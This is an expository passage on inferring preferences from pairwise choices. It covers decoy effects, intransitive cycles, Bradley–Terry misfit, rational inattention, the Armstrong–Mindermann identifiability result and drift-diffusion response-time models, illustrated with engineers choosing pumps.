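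It is still unclear why the effect appears in some settings and not others. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) points out that animals show it too, which suggests that it isn't only a by-product of reading tables of numbers. The format still matters for design tools, because they often present candidates in such tables. Drawings or prototypes may weaken the effect. Expertise may also weaken it. Simonson cites experiments in which explaining the attribute values reduced the effect without eliminating it, and an engineer already knows what an efficiency figure means. The participants in these experiments were mainly students and members of the public, so the results are only indirect evidence about engineers.

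### Picks that go round in a circle

Two-option queries cannot include a decoy, but the answers can form another pattern that no utility function fits. Suppose the designer prefers pump P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. P would then need a higher utility than Q, Q a higher utility than R, and R a higher utility than P, which is impossible. Preferences without such cycles are called transitive.

A simple rule can produce a cycle of choices. Suppose pumps P, Q and R score 2, 2.5 and 3 for efficiency and 4, 3 and 2 for lightness. The designer ignores efficiency differences of half a point or less and takes the lighter pump, but takes the more efficient pump when the difference is larger. The designer therefore chooses P over Q and Q over R, but R over P, because P and R differ by a full point of efficiency. Uneven attention to the attributes can also create cycles, even in someone with a single utility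 function.

The psychologist Amos Tversky tested the rule in 1969. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes his experiment in detail. He used five lotteries in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize. In a preliminary session, 8 of 18 students tended to choose the larger prize when the chances were close and the better chance when the chances were far apart. Over five weekly sessions, those eight chose between every pair of lotteries 20 times, and in each session they played one of their chosen lotteries for real money.

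Tversky counted a person's choices as transitive if, whenever they picked A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they also picked A over C at least half the time. He concluded that five of the eight students violated this criterion. Iverson and Falmagne later found a mistake in his statistical test, and with their corrected version only one student clearly violated it.

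Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object to the criterion itself. They imagine an adviser who meets a student three times a week and always chooses the nearer of two places. She teaches in a different building each day, so her ranking changes:

| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
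| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

The adviser prefers the alumni centre to the library on two days out of three, the library to the coffee shop on two days out of three, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre on two days out of three. Her majorities form a cycle, although her preferences are transitive every day. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. If every pick follows some transitive ranking, however often the ranking changes, then for any three options

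P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The adviser passes because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. A person fails if they pick A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 70% of the time, even though their majority choices put the options in a consistent order. They would have to rank A above B and B above C at the same time on at least 80% of occasions, so they should pick A over C at least that often.

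Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies. In the data sets they could test, violations of this inequality were no more common than the roughly 5% expected by chance. Later analyses were less favourable to transitivity. Ranyard and colleagues report strong evidence against the inequality for three of Tversky's eight students and for about a quarter of the participants in four replications. These experiments used lotteries designed to provoke cycles, so they don't show how common cycles are in ordinary design queries, but they suggest that changing tastes can't explain every cycle.

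### What a Bradley–Terry fit returns when no utilities fit

The explanation for a cycle matters less when a tool fits the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes a single, stable utility function. If the tool asks the adviser about each pair equally often, it gives all three places the same utility and predicts that she is equally likely to choose either place in any pair, even though she never chose at random.

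Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what happens in general. As answers accumulate, the fit approaches the Bradley–Terry model that is closest to the person's actual choice probabilities. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for an actual share p and a predicted share q is

D = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

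D is zero when the two shares are equal and grows as they move apart. The fit minimises the average of D over all pairs, with each pair weighted by how often the tool presents it. If some utility function matches every share, the average can reach zero and the weighting makes no difference in the long run. Otherwise, some errors remain, and they are larger on pairs that the tool seldom presents.

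Suppose the designer picks P over Q, Q over R and R over P, each two thirds of the time. With β = 1 and the average utility set to 0, unlimited answers lead to these utilities:

| Share of queries: P or Q | Q or R | R or P | Utility of P | Utility of Q | Utility of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.37 | 0 | −0.37 |
| 10% | 45% | 45% | −0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |
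| 45% | 10% | 45% | 0 | −0.37 | 0.37 |

Any of the three pumps can rank first, depending on which pair the tool neglects. In the second row, the model predicts the designer will pick P over R 68% of the time, while the true figure is 33%.

Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, proves a similar result for preferences without noise. If each option's score is its average advantage over a reference group, a cycle means that the order of at least two options depends on the group. Suppose P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P. With Q as the reference, P ranks above R, even though R beats P in a direct comparison. Klimenko doesn't consider such preferences irrational, because a preference may make sense only in its context.

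Pukdee and colleagues checked their theorem in a simulation. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no utilities could match them, but left the closest Bradley–Terry model unchanged. After 131,072 comparisons, the fitted utilities were about as close to that model as in a simulation with the original preferences, but the predicted shares were wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points for the original preferences. More comparisons had brought the fit closer to the closest Bradley–Terry model, which did not match the person's true behaviour.

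The choice of comparisons also affects predictions on real data. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four collections of preferences between written answers, then tested all the models on comparisons from one collection. The model trained on that collection predicted 82% of the test preferences. Two models trained mostly on comparisons about safety predicted 74% and 75%, partly because those comparisons covered fewer of the differences that mattered in the test.

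If the model is wrong, concentrating on the leading candidates late in a session makes the fit more accurate for those candidates and less accurate for the rest. That may suit a tool that has to recommend one pump, but not an analyst who wants to know the designer's general priorities. The builder can test the model by fitting the weights separately to two different sets of queries. If the model is right and each set is varied enough to identify the weights, the two fits will approach the same weights as answers accumulate.

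### What two-option queries avoid

Showing two options at a time prevents a third from acting as a decoy or turning one of them into a compromise, but only if no third option is visible. In Simonson's study, batteries that students couldn't choose still affected their choices. A tool that keeps the current favourite or a rejected design on screen may therefore influence choices between the two being compared.

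An extra option may also keep affecting choices after it is removed. Hedgcock, Rao and Chen ran experiments in which people chose from a set of options, one option became unavailable, and they then chose again from the rest. The share of people choosing each remaining option differed from the share among people who had known from the start which option was unavailable. A tool that mixes three-option and two-option queries could therefore carry a decoy's effect from one query to the next.

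The position of the options can matter too. Suppose the designer favours whichever pump is on the left, which adds 0.5 to that pump's log-odds of being chosen. If pump A is always on the right, its true lead of 1 over B looks like a lead of 0.5. If the tool randomises the positions, the designer chooses A 72% of the time on average, which gives an estimated lead of 0.94. Adding a constant for the left-hand position to the model can remove the remaining error. The Novartis chemists showed no clear preference for either side, so this correction may often be small.

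Earlier queries might also set a standard, or anchor, by which the designer judges later ones. After comparing pumps with efficiency scores of 1 and 5, a designer may find a one-point difference less impressive than after comparing pumps that score 3 and 4. If an anchor makes both pumps look equally worse, its effect cancels out, like that of the generous mood in Thurstone's account. But if it makes the difference between them look smaller, it lowers the estimated weight of efficiency. Randomising the order of queries would keep this effect from always falling on the same pumps, but a tool that bases each query on the previous answers can only partly randomise the order.

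Utilities that fit every two-option query may still predict the final purchase badly if the designer chooses from a full catalogue, where decoys and compromise options are present again. A tool built to predict purchases should therefore include some queries that resemble the catalogue. If its purpose is to learn the designer's trade-offs, it can rely more on pairs and vary which pumps it compares.

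## Limited attention and rules of thumb

Even when a query shows only two pumps, the designer may not read everything on the screen. A data sheet can run to many pages, and a slightly better choice may not be worth the time it takes to read them. In what economists call rational inattention, people decide how much to find out about their options and stop when further study isn't worth the effort. The theory gives another reason for picks to follow the logit formula. It also suggests that β depends on the query as well as the person, which makes a utility function harder to recover.

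### Paying for information

The standard model comes from Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*. A person starts with uncertain beliefs about how good each option is, studies the options as much as they like, and then picks whichever looks best. Studying lowers the person's utility by λ for every unit by which it reduces their uncertainty, measured as entropy. This assumption suits someone who learns by asking yes-or-no questions, each of which lowers their utility by the same amount. The person also decides what to study, so they never study a detail that couldn't change their pick.

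Suppose the designer knows that one of two pumps is better by Δ, but thinks that either could be the better one with equal probability. Let p be the probability of picking the better pump after studying them. A small increase in p raises expected utility by Δ per unit of p. With entropy in natural logarithms, where one unit is 1.44 bits, it costs λ × log(p/(1 − p)) per unit of p. The designer stops studying when the two are equal:

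log(p/(1 − p)) = Δ/λ

This is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1/λ. If Δ and λ are both 1, the designer stops at an accuracy of 73%. Compared with guessing, this much study raises expected utility by 0.23 and costs 0.11. Certainty would raise it by 0.50 but cost 0.69.

Matějka and McKay prove that the same reasoning leads to the logit model for any number of options, if the person sees no difference between them beforehand. The proof doesn't assume Gumbel noise or Luce's axiom. In their model, doubling every utility raises the stakes and so affects the picks exactly as halving λ does. A designer would therefore study the pumps more closely before a real purchase than in a practice query, and β would be higher for the purchase.

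Beliefs often do distinguish the options. The formula then gives each option an extra weight, equal to the share of picks it would receive on average across all the possibilities the designer has in mind. With two options, the log-odds become a default plus Δ/λ, where the default is the logarithm of the ratio of the two weights. Suppose pump A comes from a well-known maker, so the designer suspects that it is better before reading anything. With a gap of 1 in one direction or the other, and λ = 1, the model gives these picks:

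| Designer's initial belief that A is better | Share picking A when A is better | Share picking A when B is better |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 60% | 87% | 48% |
| 70% | 97% | 84% |
| 75% | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, the picks split almost evenly when B is better by 1, so a Bradley–Terry fit would show a near-tie. In the last row, the designer buys from the well-known maker without studying the pumps. This happens whenever the initial belief is above 73%. Such a rule of thumb can be a sensible way to avoid the effort of reading, but the picks then contain no information about which pump is better.

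People can also save effort by ignoring an attribute. Goethe University Frankfurt's *New article in Quantitative Marketing and Economics* describes a model by Sergey Turlo and colleagues, who use rational inattention to explain why shoppers overlook important attributes or consider only a shortlist of products. The Novartis chemists whose selections depended on one or two properties may have been saving effort in a similar way. A designer who cares about lightness may have no reason to check it when the pumps in a catalogue differ little in lightness, because checking would seldom change the choice. The fitted weight for lightness would then be close to zero, and it could rise if the tool began to show pumps that differed more in lightness.

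Rational inattention also changes the predicted effect of adding an option to a tool. The logit model wrongly predicts that designers will choose pump A less often if pump B is offered in two colours. In Matějka and McKay's model, a designer who knows beforehand that the two versions of B are equally good ignores one of them, so A keeps its share.

Adding an option can even raise the share of an existing one, which no random-utility model allows. Suppose a standard pump has a utility of 0.5 on any electricity supply. A household pump has a utility of 0.8 on a single-phase supply and 0 on a three-phase one, and the designer thinks the two supplies are equally likely. At λ = 1, checking the supply isn't worthwhile, so the designer always picks the standard pump. Now the tool adds an industrial pump with a utility of 10 on a three-phase supply and −10 on a single-phase one. This gives the designer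 good reason to check, and a designer who finds a single-phase supply almost always picks the household pump. Unlike a decoy, the new pump affects choices among the other pumps by making it worthwhile to check the supply.

### Differences that nobody notices

Xing builds on this theory by giving every query its own default and its own β:

log-odds of a pick = default + β × Δ

Here Δ is the utility gap that the designer would see after considering all the relevant information. The default covers prior beliefs, position on the screen and anything else that favours one option regardless of the gap. The parameter β is now an attention multiplier, which is high when the gap is easy to see and zero when the designer misses it completely. Xing treats the equation as an approximation motivated by the theory, which implies it exactly only under certain conditions.

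In this model, a person's choices may split almost evenly because the options are close in utility or because the difference is hard to see. Xing calls these comparisons "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". Suppose two pumps differ in utility by 0.2 and the designer sees the difference clearly, with β = 1. Two others differ by 4 because one needs far more maintenance, but the maintenance figures are on page 30 of the data sheet and β is 0.05. The log-odds are 0.2 in both cases, so the designer picks the better pump 55% of the time. A tool that assumes β = 1 will estimate a utility gap of 0.2 for both pairs. If the designer follows a recommendation for the worse pump, they lose 0.2 in utility in the first case and 4 in the second.

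Even in a simple task, β can vary widely between people. When Xing fitted a separate curve to each of the 25 participants in the rotated-bar experiment, β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a factor of six. The differences could reflect eyesight and effort as well as attention. If a tool sends different queries to different people, such variation also makes β differ between queries.

Some defaults can distort utility estimates even though they fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Suppose a well-known maker's name adds 1.5 to the log-odds that the designer chooses its pump over another maker's. With β = 1, the fitted model adds 1.5 to the utility of every pump with that name, and checking the model's predictions won't reveal a problem. The tool can record the maker as an attribute and estimate its effect, but the picks don't show whether the designer values the brand or uses it to avoid reading.

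### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

Differences in β can reverse a ranking even without any defaults. Xing's example has three options, A, B and C, with true utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds in favour of the better option are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.4, these are the picks:

| Query | True gap | β | Log-odds | Share picking the better option |
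|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A or C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B or C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The better option wins a majority in every query, but the log-odds don't add up as the Bradley–Terry model requires. A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 2, so A should lead C by 2.4, but the observed lead is only 0.4. No set of utilities can reproduce all three numbers, so the fitted model will get at least one of them wrong.

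For small ε, and equal numbers of each query, the compromise is easy to calculate. The fit makes each option's total lead over the other two match the observed total. Set the utility of C to 0 and call the other two fitted utilities a and b. The conditions are

(a − b) + a = ε + ε

(b − a) + b = −ε + 5ε

The solution is a = 8/3 × ε and b = 10/3 × ε, so B ranks above A. The approximation becomes less accurate as ε grows, but the order stays the same. At ε = 0.4, an exact calculation gives 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B.

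The error arises because B's advantage over C is easy to see, perhaps a headline figure on the data sheet, while A's advantages are harder to find. The fit treats B's clear win over C as evidence that B is very good. In this example, a tool could avoid the mistake by ranking the options by their majorities alone, but the ranking would not show how large the gaps are.

The tool could also check whether the log-odds add up. In the example they are off by 2, and about 20 answers to each query would put this discrepancy two standard errors from zero. A clear discrepancy rules out the Bradley–Terry model, but log-odds that add up may still contain a default such as the brand effect.

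### Why more picks do not separate attention from utility

A more flexible model might seem able to estimate the gaps, attention multipliers and defaults together. Xing proves that the picks can't determine all three. Suppose the tool has asked about pumps A and B so often that it knows the share of A to be exactly 73%, which means log-odds of 1. All of these explanations fit equally well:

| Utility gap in favour of A | β | Default in favour of A | Log-odds of A |
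|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Any value | 1 | 1 |
| −5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The same construction works for a whole catalogue. An analyst can choose any utilities and attention multipliers, calculate the log-odds they imply for each pair, and set that pair's default to make up the difference from the observed log-odds. Every explanation built this way reproduces every share exactly, so more picks won't change the explanations' relative probabilities, and the choice between them depends on the analyst's prior.

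Once defaults are ruled out, the majority choice in each pair is the better option. But the picks determine only the product βΔ for each pair, not the size of the gap Δ. This ambiguity is harmless when β is the same in every query, because β then cancels from the ratio of the weights, but it matters when β varies. Suppose β is 1 in queries that vary only efficiency and 0.5 in queries that vary only lightness. The fitted weights approach 2 for efficiency and 0.5 for lightness, a ratio of 4:1 instead of the true 2:1.

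Xing's result is this strong because the model allows each pair its own default and β. A tool's builder can restrict both, for example by assuming that the default depends only on the maker and the position on the screen, and that β depends only on the length of the data sheet. The builder can then learn more from the picks, but the accuracy of the weights depends on whether these assumptions are true.

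### A test on votes about language models

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. The data contained 57,477 comparisons among 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31%, and kept only the pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

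If one set of utilities explains the votes, the log-odds should sum to zero around every loop of models, apart from chance variation. Xing separated the log-odds into a part that utilities can reproduce and a cyclic remainder. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. In 2,000 simulations of voters who followed the fitted Bradley–Terry model, chance alone produced an average cyclic share of 2.5%. A share of 4.2% or more was unlikely under that model (p = 0.008).

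The evidence against a single set of utilities is therefore fairly strong, but the misfit is small. The best-fitting utilities lose 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed shares, or about 0.0013 bits after a rough correction for chance. By Xing's approximation, the smaller figure corresponds to a typical error of about 0.09 in log-odds that were typically about 0.7. Near an even split, that is about 2 percentage points. In the three-option example where B overtook A, the cyclic part is 31% of the total. Misfit on the scale of the Arena votes would mainly affect the order of models that are almost tied.

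The result also depends on how Xing counts ties. When each tie counted as half a win for both models, the p-value rose to 0.06, and the excess was no longer significant once pairs with few votes were added. Xing suggests the ties diluted the signal.

Uneven attention is only one possible cause of the cycles. The votes come from many people asking different questions, and pooling them can produce cycles even if every voter has stable utilities and notices everything. For example, one group of voters may care most about code and another about prose. The platform also chose which models to compare.

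A small cyclic part also doesn't show that limited attention does little harm. If voters favour long answers because length is easier to judge than accuracy, the preference adds a similar amount to every long-winded model's utility and creates no cycle, so the test can't detect the error, however large it is.

### Separating a goal from the way a person pursues it

The difficulty extends beyond attention. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a goal and a planner. The goal assigns a value to what happens, and the planner, which includes the person's biases and limits, turns the goal into behaviour. To set aside problems of estimation, they suppose that an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The observer still can't work out the goal, because for any goal there is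 a planner that produces the observed behaviour, including one that ignores the goal.

Three designers illustrate the problem. Let u be the utility function with weights 2 and 1, and suppose pump A has a utility 1 higher than pump B under u.

| Designer | Goal | How the designer chooses | Share picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | u | Tries to maximise the goal, with β = 1 | 73% |
| Second | −u | Tries to minimise the goal, with the same noise | 73% |
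| Third | None | Follows a habit that happens to match the first designer's picks | 73% |

The three designers also agree in every other query, so no query can distinguish them. But a tool built to serve the second designer's goal would recommend the worst pump in the catalogue, and the third designer would not mind which pump it recommended. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a related theorem that, without further assumptions, for any course of action an assistant follows, there is some goal under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

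When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. By this measure, the second designer is about as simple as the first, because a program can turn one into the other by adding two minus signs.

The third designer's explanation is also among the simplest. Any goal and planner that explain the picks can be run as a program to generate them, so the shortest explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the picks. The third designer's contains little more than that description. The habit can use the same weights and logistic curve as the first designer instead of a long list of answers, without treating the result as something the designer wants.

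Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation of a real person is probably more complicated than these alternatives. It has to specify the strength of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or for wine. It also has to settle which behaviour counts as a mistake, which people disagree about. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this part of the argument, but they prove the rest, assuming a programming language in which operations such as negation take little code.

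In a poker example, two opposite goals are both plausible human explanations for the same decision. Alice holds a strong hand, and Bob could beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice stays in the game. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want Bob to win and be relying on his confidence. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, we could usually find out which by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but that inference already assumes that she acts sensibly for her goal.

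They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, because people judge each other's goals and often agree. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that observation alone can't supply them. The impossibility result therefore applies to a tool that assumes nothing about its user. A tool that fits the Bradley–Terry model with a positive β already excludes the second designer, because minimising a goal amounts to a negative β.

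Ruling out perverse designers still leaves more than one reasonable explanation for the same choices. A designer who doesn't care about lightness and one who never reads the lightness column may make the same picks, and both are trying to choose a good pump, but only the second would regret a heavy pump after delivery. This ambiguity matters more to a design tool than the one between u and −u, because assuming that designers are sensible doesn't resolve it.

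### Assuming that people choose reasonably well

One reply to the impossibility result is to learn how people reason while making only modest assumptions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people moving around a grid in search of rewards. Some gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and others planned only a few steps ahead. The researchers assumed that a person reasons the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed that the person was close to optimal, to exclude people who act against their own goals. They then trained a neural network to imitate the person's planning and infer the rewards at the same time.

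The results were mixed. Learning how the person plans gave better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias did. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss outweighed the gain from learning the biases, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better overall. Under the modest assumptions, inferring the rewards was no longer obviously impossible, but it was still difficult. Part of that difficulty comes from planning a sequence of moves, which choosing between two finished pumps doesn't require.

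Weaker assumptions can also limit what an observer can learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning which actions are best. One assumption is that the person's average loss from not having taken the best actions shrinks towards zero. An observer can then identify the preferred action in each situation, but generally can't learn how the other actions compare. If the person instead makes logit errors, the observer can estimate the values of all the actions, with an accuracy that depends on how often each situation occurs. This stronger assumption is demanding, because a person would need to know the exact values of the actions to make errors in the right proportions. Matějka and McKay's chooser doesn't need to know them beforehand but has to choose optimally what to study, which is also a demanding assumption.

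Chan and colleagues showed in simulations that a known bias can make a person's goal easier to infer. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) goes further and assumes that behaviour and a known form of irrationality together reveal the goal. This can't hold for every form of irrationality. If we know that a designer always clicks on the left-hand pump, we still can't learn from their clicks which pump they prefer.

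### Queries with known right answers

A tool can also learn how a designer reasons from cases where the goal is already known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a server in a game, who earns 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With this goal known, an analyst can use the server's choices to study the server's beliefs. Shah and colleagues took the same approach, first training their network on tasks with known rewards, and approximate planning caused the same loss of accuracy.

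A design tool could give the engineer an imaginary client's utility weights and ask the engineer to choose for that client. It would then know the true utility gap between the options in each query and could plot the log-odds of the engineer's choices against it. Suppose the log-odds of picking the familiar brand are 0.8 when its pump is better by 1, and 1.3 when it is better by 2. The extra point of utility adds 0.5, so β is 0.5, and the remaining 0.3 of the 0.8 comes from the engineer's default to the familiar brand. The tool could use these two numbers to correct its estimates of the engineer's own utility gaps in similar queries.

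The correction depends on whether the engineer attends to both kinds of query in the same way. People may read more carefully when the result will affect them, or less carefully when they think they already know what they like. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that a person reasons the same way across tasks, because people may have different habits for different kinds of problem.

Test queries in which one pump is better on every attribute would be easier to write but less useful. Agranov and Ortoleva's students were much more consistent on such questions, so a β measured with these queries would be too high for queries that involve a trade-off.

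### Measuring the cost of attention from varied attributes

A third approach does not require known right answers. In *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, Kristensen and Zhu (2026) divide the options' attributes into those a person knows before studying the options, such as a price on the first page, and those the person has to look up. Other variables, such as the person's experience, affect only how hard it is to study the options.

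Suppose the designer can choose pump A, pump B or neither, and the efficiency figures are in the data sheets. The tool replaces A with a version that looks identical at first but has one more point of efficiency. Before reading, the designer can't tell the versions apart, so the default is the same for both. Any change in the log-odds of A against "neither" must then come from what the designer found out:

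λ = change in the utility of the hidden attribute / change in the log-odds

The tool can use a point of efficiency as its unit of utility. If an extra point raises the log-odds by 2 in a quiet office and by 1 in a noisy one, λ is 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second, so the same amount of attention uses up twice as much utility in the noisy office. The tool can also vary other hidden attributes to find their value relative to efficiency.

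Kristensen and Zhu prove that this works even if the designer's initial beliefs are wrong and unknown to the analyst, provided that the attributes vary enough and each option has some chance of being picked. If the designer ignores an option completely, changes in its hidden attributes don't affect the picks. A designer who buys by brand alone therefore reveals nothing about how they value the hidden attributes until the tool offers pumps that give them a reason to read further.

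This is consistent with Xing's proof because Xing lets attention and defaults vary freely from pair to pair, while Kristensen and Zhu tie them to particular variables. In the example, the tool attributes the weaker response in the noisy office to attention because it assumes that noise doesn't change how much the designer values efficiency. Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer has to bring such assumptions to the data. This one is much easier to defend than a free choice of goals, and an engineer could say whether it seems right.

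Other assumptions are harder to defend. The analyst has to know which attributes the designer sees at once, which ones take study, and which variables affect how much effort that study takes. Kristensen and Zhu know of no results for an analyst who has to infer this from the designer's picks. A tool has an advantage here because it controls the screen and can put efficiency behind a link. The model also assumes that visible attributes don't change the designer's beliefs about hidden ones. A designer who takes a high price as a sign of reliability breaks this assumption, and their apparent tolerance for high prices may partly reflect that belief.

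The utilities of visible attributes are generally harder to recover, because changing a price also changes what the designer decides to study. The analyst can identify these utilities if the designer's initial beliefs are known, but otherwise must already know part of the utility function. When people differ in ways that the analyst can't observe, the analyst can still identify the utilities of hidden attributes under similar conditions. For visible attributes, Kristensen and Zhu found no general result unless the analyst knows enough about people's beliefs or those beliefs are close to the truth.

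## Response times and gaze as extra evidence

A tool can get more evidence from each query by recording how long the designer takes to answer and, with an eye tracker, where they look. People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other, so a slow pick suggests a small utility gap. If a designer always picks pump A over B and D, but takes eight seconds to reject B and three to reject D, then D probably has lower utility than B, which the picks alone would not show.

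### Evidence that builds up to a threshold

Psychologists often explain the link between speed and preference with the drift-diffusion model. The designer begins a query with a running total of zero. As they think, evidence for pump A raises the total and evidence for pump B lowers it. They pick A when the total reaches +a, and B when it reaches −a. The total moves towards the better pump's threshold at an average speed equal to the utility gap Δ, but it also varies at random. When the gap is large, the total usually reaches the correct threshold before random variation takes it to the wrong one, so the pick is fast and reliable. When the gap is small, the total takes longer to reach a threshold and is more likely to reach the wrong one.

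Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a simple version of the model, in which reading the query takes a fixed time before the evidence starts to build up. If the random movement has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2aΔ))

mean decision time = (a/Δ) × tanh(aΔ)

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a, so a designer who demands more evidence before deciding chooses more consistently but more slowly. Doubling the threshold a doubles β and makes a choice between two equally good pumps take four times as long.

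Response times can also help distinguish whether a person chooses consistently because the utility gap Δ is large or because the decision threshold a is high, which choices alone can't do. The log-odds of choosing A equal 2aΔ, and the share of A choices minus the share of B choices, divided by the mean decision time, equals Δ/a. Suppose two designers both choose A 73% of the time, but the first takes 10 seconds on average and the second takes 2.5. According to the model, the second designer has twice the utility gap and half the threshold. This assumes that the random movement per second is the same in both people, which neither choices nor response times can confirm.

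The next table shows how many answers a tool needs to measure one gap with a standard error of 10%. These numbers apply if the model is right, the threshold and the reading time are known, and a choice between equal pumps takes 10 seconds on average.

| βΔ | How often the designer picks the better option | Mean decision time | Answers needed, picks alone | Answers needed, picks and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
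| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.0 s | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 9.2 s | 510 | 430 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 6.9 s | 230 | 100 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 3.9 s | 600 | 41 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.0 s | 22,000 | 20 |

Response times add almost nothing near a tie, because small changes in the utility gap barely affect them. They help most when the designer hardly ever errs, because choices alone then give little information about the size of the gap, but a decision at βΔ = 10 takes half as long as one at βΔ = 5.

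### Revealing a preference without assuming a noise distribution

The drift-diffusion model makes its own assumptions about noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume much less. In their framework, the utility gap varies from one occasion to the next, and a larger momentary gap produces a faster pick. The rule that links gaps to times has to be the same whichever pump is ahead, but the analyst doesn't need to know the rule or the distribution of the noise. Their main theorem states that A's average utility is at least as high as B's if

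share of A × F_A(t) ≥ share of B × F_B(t) for every time t

where F_A(t) is the fraction of A picks that take no longer than t, and F_B(t) is the same fraction for B. In other words, however early the analyst stops the clock, the designer must have picked A at least as often as B. If the picks split evenly overall, the picks of B have to be slower. If A has a clear majority, the picks of B may be somewhat faster.

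The condition guards against lopsided noise, as in the earlier example of a designer who sometimes has to carry pump A up a ladder. B was better by 1 on average, but A was ahead by 1 on 73% of days and behind by 6.4 on the rest. Suppose the time taken to choose, in seconds, is 10 divided by the size of the gap between the pumps at that moment. The table compares this designer with one who truly prefers A by 1 and has ordinary Bradley–Terry noise with β = 1.

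| Time limit | Ordinary noise: picks of A | Ordinary noise: picks of B | Ladder: picks of A | Ladder: picks of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 2% | 0.2% | 0% | 27% |
| 5 s | 27% | 5% | 0% | 27% |
| 10 s | 50% | 12% | 73% | 27% |
| None | 73% | 27% | 73% | 27% |

The final shares are identical, but the designer with the ladder picks B in every fast choice. The condition fails, so the analyst draws no conclusion, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit would wrongly put A ahead. The theorem doesn't show that B is better either, because A was picked more often overall.

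This caution loses nothing when the usual models are right. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the condition always holds for the better option if the noise is symmetric, as in the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models, or if the data come from a drift-diffusion model.

If the noise is symmetric and has the same shape in every query, the analyst can use response times to predict a choice the designer has never faced. Suppose the designer has compared A with D and B with D, but never A with B. The analyst finds the time by which the designer has picked B in half of all queries between B and D. A pick made at exactly that time reflects a momentary gap equal to B's average lead over D. If the designer has picked A by that same time in 73% of queries between A and D, then A's momentary lead over D exceeds B's average lead in 73% of those queries, so the designer should pick A over B 73% of the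 time. Without response times, the analyst would have to assume a specific noise curve to make this prediction.

In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) extend the theorem to other properties of hidden preferences and test the approach on existing data. One test used an experiment in which two ways of presenting a choice pushed people towards opposite answers. From the answers and response times under both presentations, the economists estimated the share of people who truly preferred each option, assuming that both presentations influenced a truly indifferent person equally strongly. The estimates came very close to the shares observed under a neutral presentation, which the original experiment also included.

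### Times in an experiment with known gaps

Researchers can't observe the true utility gap between two options, but they can study a perceptual task in which the gap between stimuli is known. In the rotated-bar experiment that Xing reanalysed, a single choice gave almost no information about how much closer one bar was to the target angle than the other. The response time gave 0.035 bits about the size of this gap, several hundred times as much as the choice.

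On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. The drift-diffusion model predicts about the same drop for someone with the group's overall β of 1.14, if people spent roughly 0.4 seconds of each response seeing the bars and entering the answer. But a single response time is only weak evidence of the gap's size, since there were four possible sizes, or up to 2 bits of uncertainty. The task also had a correct answer and took a second or two, whereas a choice between pumps involves taste and a page of figures.

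### What learners gain from timing

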